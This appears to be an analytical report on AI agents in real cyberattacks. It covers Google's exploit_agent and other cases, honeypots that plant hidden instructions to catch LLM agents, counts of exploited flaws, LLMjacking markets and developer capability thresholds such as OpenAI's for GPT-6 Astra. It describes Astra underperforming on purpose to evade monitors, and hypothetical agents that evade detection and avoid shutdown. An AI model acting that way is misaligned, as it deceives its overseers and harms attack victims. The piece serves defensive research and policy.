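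On 16 November, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence was a system called exploit_agent, which analysts found on an unprotected server. The system used several language models to monitor popular web applications for security fixes, work out which flaw each fix repaired, write an exploit and run it.

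The server also held stolen data and scripts for later stages of an attack. Records of the victims suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But NDTV notes that Google did not say how many organisations were affected, and did not link any exploit from exploit_agent to the stolen data. The agent may have obtained the data, but the operator may equally have taken it by guessing passwords, for which the server also held a script, or through break-ins that didn't involve AI. Google may have private records that show how the data was taken, but outsiders can't check them.

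Some press coverage went further than Google did. Rediff called this the first observed cyberattack in which an AI system found and exploited flaws by itself, and TechRadar put "fully autonomous cyberattack" in its headline. Google's statement covers only discovery and exploitation. Nobody has reported that the agent chose France as a target, ran the later scripts or decided what to steal. "Discovery" here means working out an n-day from its fix, not finding a zero-day.

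Comments in the configuration file were in Russian, and one described the system as a "pilot", Help Net Security reports. Another was an instruction to enter the keys for the models "here, not in the chat", according to NTN24. That sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so AI may have written part of the harness, though a human colleague could have left the same note.

### How Google's claims changed during 2026

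Google has published more reports on this subject than any other company. In February, it wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents.

In a May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it against many victims, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. The analysts inferred that AI was involved because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The exploit bypassed a second login check and worked only for someone who already had a valid password. The same report described a suspected Chinese group that used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

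The six-hour campaign came in September, when Google's analysts had not yet observed attackers using a fully autonomous pipeline on real targets. On 30 October, Google reported that its investigators were finding ARTEX and similar frameworks in live intrusions. In November, exploit_agent appeared, along with the claim that no human was in the loop.

Commenting on the October report, co-author Rohit Nambiar told iTnews that Google had no evidence of fully autonomous hacking. Just over two weeks separate that report from the one on exploit_agent. His statement is consistent with the exploit_agent report if "fully autonomous" means a whole intrusion, because exploit_agent automated only part of one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google said in its November report that it expected attacks to move towards fully agentic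 intrusions, which implies that these had not yet happened.

The progression from interest to experiments to live use is probably real, because other companies reported similar changes over the same months. But Google relied on different evidence each time, so its findings are not repeated measurements of the same thing. It inferred AI's role from a piece of code in May, investigated an intrusion for the September report, and found an unprotected server for the November one. Something like exploit_agent could already have existed in May on a server that nobody found.

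### The cases side by side

| Case | Reported by | Stages the AI carried out | Operator | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Most steps, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data | State-backed group | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| JadePuffer | Sysdig | Nearly the whole intrusion | One person | One ransomware attack |
| Attempts on 460 targets | Unit 42 | Listing targets, looking up flaws, starting attacks | Skill unknown | Three successes, some basic data taken |
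| Six-hour campaign | Google | Scanning and theft of login details | Skill unknown; had already broken into a cloud account | Thousands of credentials compromised |
| PaperCut servers | GreyNoise | Writing, testing and running exploits | Skill unknown | 395 organisations compromised |
| South Korean finance | CrowdStrike | Finding flaws and breaking into services | Probably one person; skill unclear | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |
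| Captured agent | Symantec | None observed; designed for a whole attack | Skill unknown | None |
| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike | Most commands, under human orders | Experienced spying group | Nine organisations confirmed, about 140 likely |
| Educational institutions | Kaspersky | Steps after a manual break-in | Skill unknown | Administrator accounts compromised, database exported |
| exploit_agent | Google | Finding flaws and running exploits | Skill unknown | Stolen data on the server, with no published link to the agent |

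The cases with the most automation did not have the most confirmed harm, so the degree of autonomy is a poor measure of damage. The two agents that supposedly needed no human during an attack, Symantec's and exploit_agent, have no confirmed victims, while an attacker with hundreds of agents and a well-chosen target compromised 395 organisations.

The evidence is weakest in the operator column. Investigators give a firm view of the attackers' ability or backing in only two cases, GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda, and both involved established groups. Support for the spread claim would require a documented attack by someone who could not have done it without AI, and none of the ten cases is one.

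### What case reports can and can't prove

One well-documented case is enough to refute the statement that something has never happened. After the PaperCut campaign, nobody can reasonably argue that agents work only in laboratories. But even a hundred cases can't tell us how common such attacks are, because the number that companies publish depends on much more than the number that take place:

published cases = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as AI × share published.

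Suppose there are 1,000 attacks that use AI agents in a quarter. Victims notice 20 percent of them, investigators recognise AI in 10 percent of those, and companies publish 25 percent of the cases that investigators recognise, which makes five published cases. If investigators then learn what ARTEX looks like and recognise AI in 40 percent of the attacks that victims notice, companies publish 20 cases, although the number of attacks has not changed.

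Some of the increase in reported cases since September is probably due to attacks being easier to recognize. iTnews reports that ARTEX leaves its own name in files and accounts, and Google has given its security team rules for detecting it, so ARTEX is much easier to count than a private framework that leaves no name. The rest of the increase may be real, since ARTEX did not exist before July, but the published cases don't show how much is due to each cause.

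Some kinds of attacker are also more likely to be detected than others. Google found exploit_agent on an unprotected server, CrowdStrike found the South Korean attacker's files in open folders, and the operator Symantec reported sent a complete set of instructions to a decoy. GTG-1002 used a model whose developer could monitor its use. An attacker who secured their server and ran a downloaded model could have avoided all four kinds of exposure.

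Uneven detection can make careless attackers seem much more common than they are. If careful and careless attackers each launched 100 attacks, and investigators caught 5 of the careful attacks and 40 of the careless ones, careless attackers would account for 89 percent of the known cases but only half of all attacks. There is also an opposite bias, because banks, foreign ministries and large companies can pay for an investigation, while a small business may never learn how someone got in. Experienced spying groups that target these larger organizations may therefore be overrepresented, and we don't know which bias is stronger.

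The companies also choose which cases to publish, and a "first" attracts more attention than a routine intrusion. Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack of its kind, and Google and Anthropic also presented their cases as firsts. A news site published CrowdStrike's figure of 140 compromised targets, but CrowdStrike's own report confirmed nine. This doesn't make the underlying findings wrong, but the confirmed figures deserve more weight than the accompanying descriptions.

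When an agent writes the commands used in an attack, even a perfect record of those commands would leave the operator's skill uncertain, because they reflect the agent's ability. Before AI, investigators could infer a good deal about intruders from how they worked, but now a beginner and an expert who give the same agent the same goal may leave nearly identical traces. Transcripts like those from Vapor Panda are especially valuable because they preserve what the person contributed. A company that recovers such transcripts could count how often the operator had to correct the agent and assess how much technical knowledge each correction required. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

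### Sceptical readings

Many of the people who investigate these attacks describe them more calmly than news headlines do. In @IT's *AIがサイバー攻撃の実行役になった2025年 攻防の実情をGoogleセキュリティCTOに聞いた*, Shane Huntley, chief technology officer of Google's threat intelligence group, called Anthropic's GTG-1002 case a real warning but said that no fundamentally new type of attack had appeared and that there was no need to panic. Meyers similarly said that AI mainly makes existing methods faster and more widespread.

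The lack of new techniques is a good argument against the idea that agents have made existing defences useless but, as with Mirai, it is not evidence against the claim that the ability to attack is spreading to more people. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers said that automation has lowered the barriers to attack. He also said that Vapor Panda was already sophisticated and gained the ability to target hundreds of organisations at once. His best-known case is therefore evidence that automation helps existing attackers reach more targets, rather than evidence that it brings in new attackers.

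Nambiar was more dismissive. He called the activity in Google's October report "unsophisticated skids firing into the sky to see what would happen". "Skids", or script kiddies, run other people's attack tools without much understanding of them. He meant this as reassurance, but if he is right, it is some of the best evidence for the spread claim, because investigators confirmed data theft in some of the attacks that the report covers. However, part of this activity overlaps with Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers a group aligned with the Chinese state, so either Nambiar was talking about other operators or the experts disagree about who is skilled.

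Another reason for doubt is that current agents are easy to notice. Google says that they trade stealth for speed, and its investigators saw ordinary security software block some of them. But defenders may notice an attack too late to stop it. If an agent gains administrator rights in three hours and the security team takes four to respond, the alert helps mainly with the clean-up. The FBI similarly says that ARTEX's traffic may set off alarms but leaves defenders little time to coordinate. Easy detection protects organisations that have someone on duty much more than it protects the neglected systems where ARTEX works best.

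Agents and their users also produce many exploits that don't work. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, probably written by language models, and none of them worked. Counts of published exploits can therefore overstate ability. This concern applies less to an agent that can run its own code, see that it has failed and try again, as the agents in the PaperCut campaign could when they tested their exploits.

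## Counts, prices and losses in the field

Researchers need totals, not just case reports, to tell how common attacks with AI agents are and how much damage they do. Google counts the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit each month, several groups run decoys that record whoever connects to them, and stolen access to AI models now has a market price. Attackers exploited about 70 percent more vulnerabilities a month in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025, but the totals don't show how much of that rise AI caused.

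### Exploited vulnerabilities

The most useful counts come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, which covers vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. New entries in CVE, a shared catalogue that numbers most publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

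In November, Help Net Security wrote that disclosures and exploits had both nearly doubled between January and August. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives a smaller rise in exploitation over a different period, from an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to 18 a month so far in 2026.

Zero-days rose less, from an average of 8 a month to 11, although August alone had 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). If the overall totals include the zero-days, exploited n-days rose from about 3 a month to about 7. This fits the analysts' suggestion, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*, that it is "possible" that attackers use AI to study fixes and announcements and quickly turn known flaws into exploits. The counts can't confirm this hypothesis.

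Attackers exploited 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. This percentage depends heavily on how many harmless flaws people catalogue. *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (ilSoftware.it) reports that automated numbering inflates the total. The Linux kernel, for example, accounts for about 5,000 entries, and Google saw no exploited zero-days among them. If software makers catalogued twice as many harmless flaws, the exploited percentage would halve even if attacks stayed the same.

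Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, or from about 2 a month to about 9. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the analysts, told Greig that attackers can usually exploit such flaws reliably and on a wide scale. Attackers also had more high-risk flaws to choose from, as monthly disclosures grew from 131 in January to 350 in August.

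All these figures count flaws, not victims. The PaperCut campaign compromised 395 organisations, but a count like Google's would rise only by the few flaws it exploited. If agents mainly help attackers reach more victims through the same flaws, the count could stay almost flat while the damage grew substantially.

### How unusual was August?

A simple check shows whether 22 zero-days in one month could be chance. If zero-days appear independently of each other at a steady average rate λ, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k is

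P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 11, the probabilities for 22 and above add up to about 0.2 percent. But August stands out because it was the highest of eight months, so it is fairer to ask how often at least one month in eight would reach 22. That probability is

1 − (1 − 0.00225)^8 ≈ 1.8 percent.

The average of 11 also includes August. Eight months at 11 make 88 zero-days, and subtracting August's 22 leaves 66 for the other seven months, or about 9.4 a month. With λ = 9.4, the chance of 22 or more in a given month falls to about 0.03 percent, so random variation around a steady rate is a poor explanation for August's count.

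The assumption that zero-days occur independently is weak. An attacker may need two flaws in the same product, and one investigation can uncover several at once. In September, for example, Citrix fixed two exploited zero-days in its NetScaler product together. If all zero-days came in pairs, at an average of 5.5 pairs a month, the chance of at least 11 pairs in a given month would be 2.5 percent, and the chance of at least one such month over eight months would be about 18 percent. August would then be only a little unusual. Google's analysts likewise warn that software makers' disclosure schedules and bursts of attacks can easily shift the monthly counts.

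August also accounted for more than half of the year's increase. Eight months at the 2025 average would have brought 64 zero-days. Eight months at the 2026 average comes to 24 more, and 14 of those extra zero-days came in August.

Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026). The total fell by 22 percent and then rose by 15 percent, so an AI effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. At the average rate for its first eight months, 2026 would end with about 132. Without August, the rate would give about 113, still somewhat above the range of 60 to 100 that Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) describes as usual since the pandemic. The increase is probably real, but only the autumn figures can show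 whether August was the start of a trend.

### Whose AI?

Attackers' use of AI could explain the increase, but so could better detection, as with published cases. If investigators detected 55 percent of zero-days instead of 40 percent, the count would rise from 8 to 11, the increase Google reported, even if the attacks had not changed.

Defenders' AI can also increase exploitation by finding flaws that attackers use once they are disclosed. In early 2026, Hacktron's AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined within seven days. The attackers may or may not have used AI to write their exploits.

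Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers pointing their agents at important systems. Publishing such flaws leads to fixes, but it also gives attackers a list of flaws worth exploiting at organisations that are slow to install the fixes.

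Nobody knows how many flaws AI has found. CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI, and cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. Disclosures were also growing before agents became common. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to figures in Greig's article, or about 29 percent a year. A doubling within eight months is much faster, so something probably changed in 2026, but the change may have been mostly on the defenders' side.

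Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Either AI isn't yet good enough to find important unknown flaws at scale, or attackers are finding them with AI and keeping them secret. He told ITPro he thinks the second is less likely, because so many researchers are working on the same problem. The first is doubtful for the best models, since GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days in Chrome's V8. But Astra reached its first customers in September, after the period Google's data covers, and few attackers can use it without safeguards.

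Zero-day counts are more relevant to the frontier claim than to the spread claim. In Computer Weekly's breakdown of 42 zero-days exploited in 2025, Google firmly attributed the first use of 15 to spyware vendors, 12 to states and nine to financially motivated criminals. Most of these attackers already had money and specialists. A rise in n-day exploitation would be better evidence about newcomers, because n-days are the flaws that current agents handle best.

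### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Attacks came quickly in several recent cases. Attackers went after flaws in PaperCut and BeyondTrust software within four days. *Proof Over Prediction*, by the security firm Zenity, reports that the firm's decoys recorded attacks on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, within five days of a critical flaw becoming public. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* puts the gap between disclosure and breach at under 72 hours. That figure is hard to use without knowing whether it describes a typical case or the quickest ones.

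Reports of fast exploitation can become more common without attackers getting faster, because more flaws are disclosed. If attackers always exploited one flaw in a thousand within four days, January's 5,045 disclosures would lead to about five such cases and August's 10,740 to about eleven.

The most recent months also look faster than they are. An analyst who examines August's vulnerabilities in early September can only find the ones that attackers exploited within about five weeks. The slower cases haven't happened yet. To avoid this, researchers can fix a window of d days, wait until it has closed for every flaw, and calculate

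F(d) = flaws exploited within d days of disclosure / all flaws disclosed in that month.

F(7) would be best calculated for high-risk flaws only, because automated numbering would otherwise inflate the denominator. Analysts would have to assign the risk rating before they knew whether anyone had exploited the flaw. A month-to-month rise in F(7) would then be good evidence that exploitation was getting faster, but it would not show whether attackers had used AI.

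By contrast, the hundreds of AI-written exploits for PHP that didn't work show that many people can now produce something that looks like an exploit without being able to make one that works. The security community also had to check each one. If there were 300 and each took half an hour, that would be 150 hours of skilled work, which no count of exploited vulnerabilities would include.

Attacks can be fast even when many of the exploits posted online don't work. Someone who posts code for attention doesn't have to test it, but an attacker can have an agent test each version and discard the failures, and needs only one that works. The number of exploits posted online is therefore a bad indicator of the technical barrier, and the number of days until the first working exploit is a better one.

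### Counting agents with decoys

Honeypots could in principle measure the share of attacks that come from agents, which case reports can't. Palisade Research built some for this purpose in 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers on ten internet addresses that looked poorly secured and accepted remote logins. The servers showed visitors text containing hidden instructions, which a language model may obey but an ordinary attack script ignores.

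A person could also read the text and respond, so Palisade measured response times. In its tests, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not identify an agent, because scripts are even faster. Palisade calls a visitor that follows the instructions a "potential" agent and one that also responds quickly a "confirmed" agent. One early visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person.

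In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed totals of 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or one potential agent for about every 1.2 million attempts. The 14 detections came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

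The decoys therefore recorded eight potential agents in roughly the first three months and only six more over most of 2025, from a similar number of attempts. They recorded no increase during a year in which Anthropic caught a state-backed group using Claude for espionage, but a trend would be very hard to see in such small numbers. If three detections come from a Poisson process, the 95 percent interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8.

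The traps also miss some agents. In Palisade's tests with GPT-4o, one kind of hidden instruction worked 82 percent of the time on one agent design and 6 percent on another. A second kind worked every time on both, but developers have since trained models to resist such instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the makers of the original decoys, gives this as a reason to look for other methods. It also cites an attack agent that recognised open-source honeypots 97 percent of the time when its instructions included clues about what to look for, and 19 percent without them.

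If the traps catch a share s of the agents that visit, the true number of agents is about 3/s. A catch rate of 10 percent would mean 30 agents among the 16.6 million attempts, and a rate of 1 percent would mean 300, which is less than 0.002 percent of the total. Unless the traps caught far less than 1 percent of agents, agents made up a tiny part of the traffic to these servers in 2025.

Agents may have been a larger part of the danger than their small share of the attempts on Palisade's decoys suggests. One address made more than 156,000 of those attempts, far more than an agent might need to break into a real server. Agents may also have been attacking other kinds of systems. ARTEX, for example, does best against neglected portals and old services. It came out seven months after the last month shown on the dashboard.

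Pasquini and colleagues propose decoys that don't rely on hidden instructions. To get something useful, such as login details, the visitor must first write a short text or wait for a slow response. The wording helps identify the model, and the way the visitor handles delays helps identify the harness. In laboratory tests, this approach identified the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time and the right harness out of four 92 percent of the time. It would probably do worse on the open internet, where attackers may use models that the researchers never tested. Such decoys could still show from month to month how many attackers use open-weight models.

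### Decoys that imitate AI services

Symantec's decoy, which posed as an AI service, received 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, the average address sent about six requests. Scanners that look for open services and move on would be expected to produce this pattern, and most of them need not involve AI.

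In a similar experiment at the Technical University of Denmark, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026, *OllamaDrama*) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated searches for such services and the models on them, but the researchers also saw attempts to break in and install cryptocurrency miners.

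The median address sent two or three requests, depending on the type of decoy, while the busiest sent 63,690, or about 22 percent of the total. Because a single program can change the number of requests so much, the number of addresses is a somewhat safer measure, though neither shows how many agents there were.

Figures for AI traffic on ordinary websites have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) reports Thales, a security company, as saying that the number of AI-driven bot requests it blocked each day grew from 2 million to 25 million during 2025. But these bots include AI crawlers and assistants that fetch pages for ordinary users. Thales can also count only AI programs that identify themselves or that its software detects, and an attacker who runs a private model has no reason to declare it. Palisade's measure showed no growth that year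 because it counted something different.

### The price of stolen model access

Prices reflect the technical barrier more directly than most of these counts do, because money is one of the barrier's four components. Criminals steal access to models, a practice called LLMjacking, and resell it through online shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers". The shops charge $0.10 to $25 per million tokens for access to both leading models and models with bypassed safeguards.

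At these prices, the tokens that cost AISI $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cost between $7 and about $1,830. Such a wide range is of little use for estimating what an attack costs unless we also know which model the buyer gets and whether the access keeps working.

Stolen access isn't always the cheapest. In AISI's range tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $0.012 per million tokens at advertised prices, roughly an eighth of the lowest black-market price. The comparison is rough because agents reread a lot of text, which developers bill at a discount. But it suggests that many buyers are paying for something other than low cost, perhaps a stronger model. Symantec's researchers add that hijacked access hides the attacker's identity and avoids account bans. For attackers content with an open-weight model, cost was already no longer much of an obstacle.

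The black-market price of model access could fall because thieves are stealing more of it, buyers have switched to open-weight models, or developers have cut their official prices. To separate these causes, researchers could track one model's black-market price over time and compare it with the official price. Even then, cost per success would measure the barrier better than price per token. Halving the number of tokens an agent needs would lower this cost as much as a 50 percent discount, without changing the black-market price.

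The victims' bills are much larger. In several cases Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst ones they reached $1 million before the abuse ended. At Astra's median cost, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs on Zero Energy. The charges show how much computing a thief can get, but not what it was used for, since buyers may use stolen access to write spam or ordinary software. The theft itself doesn't require an agent. In one case, a botnet used leaked credentials to send millions of requests in about a day.

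### Losses and the share due to AI

The bills are losses connected with AI, but they are not damage done by attack agents. The FBI's figure of $893 million for 2025 does not measure that damage either, since most of the total came from investment fraud and it covers only complaints that mentioned AI. A company whose network an agent broke into may see only a stolen password and an encrypted server, and so may not mention AI in its complaint.

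Other records of losses have similar limits. A public cryptocurrency ledger can show that a victim paid a ransom, but not how the attacker got in. An insurer may learn the point of entry from an investigation, but may not learn what part an agent played unless someone recovers the agent's logs. Statistics on the causes of breaches are most useful for showing how much exploit counts leave out. According to Google's cloud report, compromised identities, such as stolen logins, underpinned 83 percent of incidents. Agents that try stolen passwords faster could therefore do considerable harm without raising the count of exploited vulnerabilities.

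Suppose, however, that investigators knew exactly which attackers had used AI. They would still have to work out what would have happened without it. If L₁ is the actual loss and L₀ is the loss that would have occurred if attackers had had no AI, the share due to AI is

(L₁ − L₀) / L₁.

If 600 of 1,000 equally costly break-ins involved AI, but the attackers would have carried out 540 of those 600 without it, AI is responsible for 60 break-ins, or 6 percent of the losses, even though it was used in 60 percent of the cases. The difference matters more as AI use spreads. Google's John Hultquist told Cybersecurity Dive that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, the share of attacks that involve AI is close to 100 percent and does not measure how much harm AI adds.

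L₀ can't be observed directly, but researchers could use the release of a free harness to estimate it. They could compare attacks on the kinds of systems ARTEX handles well with attacks on other systems, before and after July 2026. If monthly attacks rose from 100 to 150 on the first group and from 100 to 120 on the second, the harness might explain the extra 30. This estimate would be better than counting news reports, but it would be too high if defenders had neglected the first group more over the same months, and too low if agents had also increased attacks on the second.

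Defenders' use of AI also makes total losses harder to interpret. If agents let attackers do 20 percent more damage and AI tools let defenders prevent about as much, total losses would hardly change. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that AI had no effect on attacks, and would be surprised if losses rose because defenders later fell behind.

### How far "limited impact" is a finding

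The data do rule out some large effects. If agents had increased the number of exploited vulnerabilities tenfold by August 2026, Google would have recorded about 100 a month instead of 18, unless its investigators had missed nearly all of them. Palisade's decoys also make it unlikely that agents carried out a large share of the indiscriminate attacks on poorly secured servers in 2025.

It is mostly an assumption for the number of victims and the money they lost. If attackers compromised twice as many organisations through each flaw, or used stolen passwords more often, Google's counts would not show it. The exploitation data also stop in August 2026, just as Mandiant began to find ARTEX in its investigations and before the campaigns against PaperCut servers, South Korean banks and Vapor Panda's more than 200 targets became public.

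Some of the missing numbers probably exist in private records. Mandiant and CrowdStrike know how many intrusions they investigate each quarter, and they could publish the share in which they found traces of an agent. That share would depend on who hires them and how well they recognise agents, but it would at least have a denominator. They could also report the number of victims of each exploited vulnerability, using the same criteria each time, so that a campaign against 395 organisations would no longer count the same as one against a single company.

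## Thresholds set by developers and governments

Field counts arrive months late, so AI developers and the European Union have tried to set capability thresholds in advance. These are the levels of model capability at which someone has to act. OpenAI has published enough about its thresholds for outsiders to follow how it applied them to GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

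OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $100 billion is about 230 times what victims of data breaches reported losing to the FBI in 2025. The framework has two levels for cyber ability:

| Level | The model can do at least one of these | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
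| High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities useful in real operations | Security controls, protection against misuse before release, and protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

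OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, it can commission a "deep dive", such as an assessment by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

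OpenAI's later post on cyber resilience defines High more loosely than the framework does. Under the post, a model reaches High if it can develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. This includes models that help a person carry out an operation, while the framework covers only models that automate one. A chatbot that saves an expert several days might therefore meet the post's definition but not the framework's.

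### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European Union

Google DeepMind has changed the cyber threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework more than once. The first version, from May 2024, included a threshold for models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. In February 2025 the company replaced this with a threshold for models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. By September 2025 the threshold applied to models that give attackers enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. The first two versions came closer to measuring the technical barrier than the September version because they were based on the attacker's skill and the cost of an attack, respectively.

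DeepMind runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level. If a model reaches it, the company must make a written case that its safeguards are adequate, and an internal governance body must accept that case before general release.

Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation, but set no level at which safeguards became required. Anthropic committed to consulting experts and considering tiered access for users. This kind of policy lets a company respond to unforeseen capabilities, but without a set threshold, outsiders can't tell when the company has failed to respond.

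The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that developers who sign it must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, "such as by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Lowering the barriers is therefore part of the risk, but the code sets no threshold for it. Each developer defines its own measurable tiers, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the EU's AI Office.

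### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and it did so as a precaution. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that OpenAI had "determined" that the model could develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or help with stealthy intrusions. But a developer can treat a model as High, which means applying the safeguards, without having established that the model has the ability.

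On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, the next level up. Before deciding whether Astra was Critical, the company paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

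On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra was. It cited the benchmark results, the two zero-days in Chrome's V8, and tests in which experts tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the underlying machine, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

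This is strong evidence of ability, but how well it fits the definition is a matter of judgement. The framework requires exploits in "many" critical systems without giving a number, and the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. A model can also reach Critical by attacking hardened targets when given a general goal. AISI's later finding that Astra could take over Zero Energy supports a Critical rating by this route, though the model started inside the network.

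OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before the designation, and released Astra two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the release as consistent with the company's framework because the company had strengthened its safeguards. These included encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its internal use was then restricted for a period.

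The weak point is the order of events. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August, and no revised version seems to have appeared since. OpenAI used the same post to set out what Astra's safeguards had to prevent and to judge them sufficient, so outsiders had little chance to compare them with a standard fixed in advance.

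Two later OpenAI documents add some of the missing detail but don't replace the thresholds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, gives early guidelines for the written safety arguments the company wants before a training run continues, though a framework to codify them was still in preparation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers containment during research, testing before internal use and protection against misuse after release.

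### "Shown to be crossed" and "not ruled out"

Suppose a threshold is a success rate of 50 percent on some target, and testers calculate a 95 percent interval for the model's true rate. If the whole interval lies above 50 percent, they have shown that the model exceeds the threshold, and if it lies below, they have ruled that out, at least for that set-up. If the interval includes 50 percent, the result is inconclusive.

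With ten attempts, the Wilson interval used earlier for AISI's ranges gives the following:

- 9 or 10 successes show that the model has crossed the threshold.
- 0 or 1 success rules it out.
- 2 to 8 successes leave the question open.

Most possible results are therefore inconclusive. With 100 attempts, the inconclusive range narrows to 41 to 59 successes, but expert assessments of hardened systems are slow and costly, and nobody runs a hundred of them in a few days. A developer will usually act late if it waits until it has shown that a model crossed the threshold, and will often act unnecessarily if it acts whenever it can't rule that out.

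More attempts don't remove the risk of under-elicitation, so OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. A newer problem is that Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it instructs the model to do so, but it makes a reassuring test result less reliable. For deliberate underperformance, the framework calls for either finding a better way of testing or assuming a cautious upper bound.

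### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a threshold for much more capable systems. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, defines these agents (HACCAs) as AI systems that can run multi-stage campaigns on their own at the level of today's top criminal groups or state-backed hackers. According to Just Security, a HACCA must at least be able to carry out an operation that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and a budget of at least $1 million. Its example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people.

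A HACCA would have to sustain itself after breaking in. Ee and colleagues describe five tactics for this, including setting up its own infrastructure, collecting login details, evading detection and avoiding shutdown. It might also need to obtain money and computing power. A model could be Critical in OpenAI's sense without these abilities. For example, it could find zero-days in every major browser but be unable to stay hidden in a network for a month.

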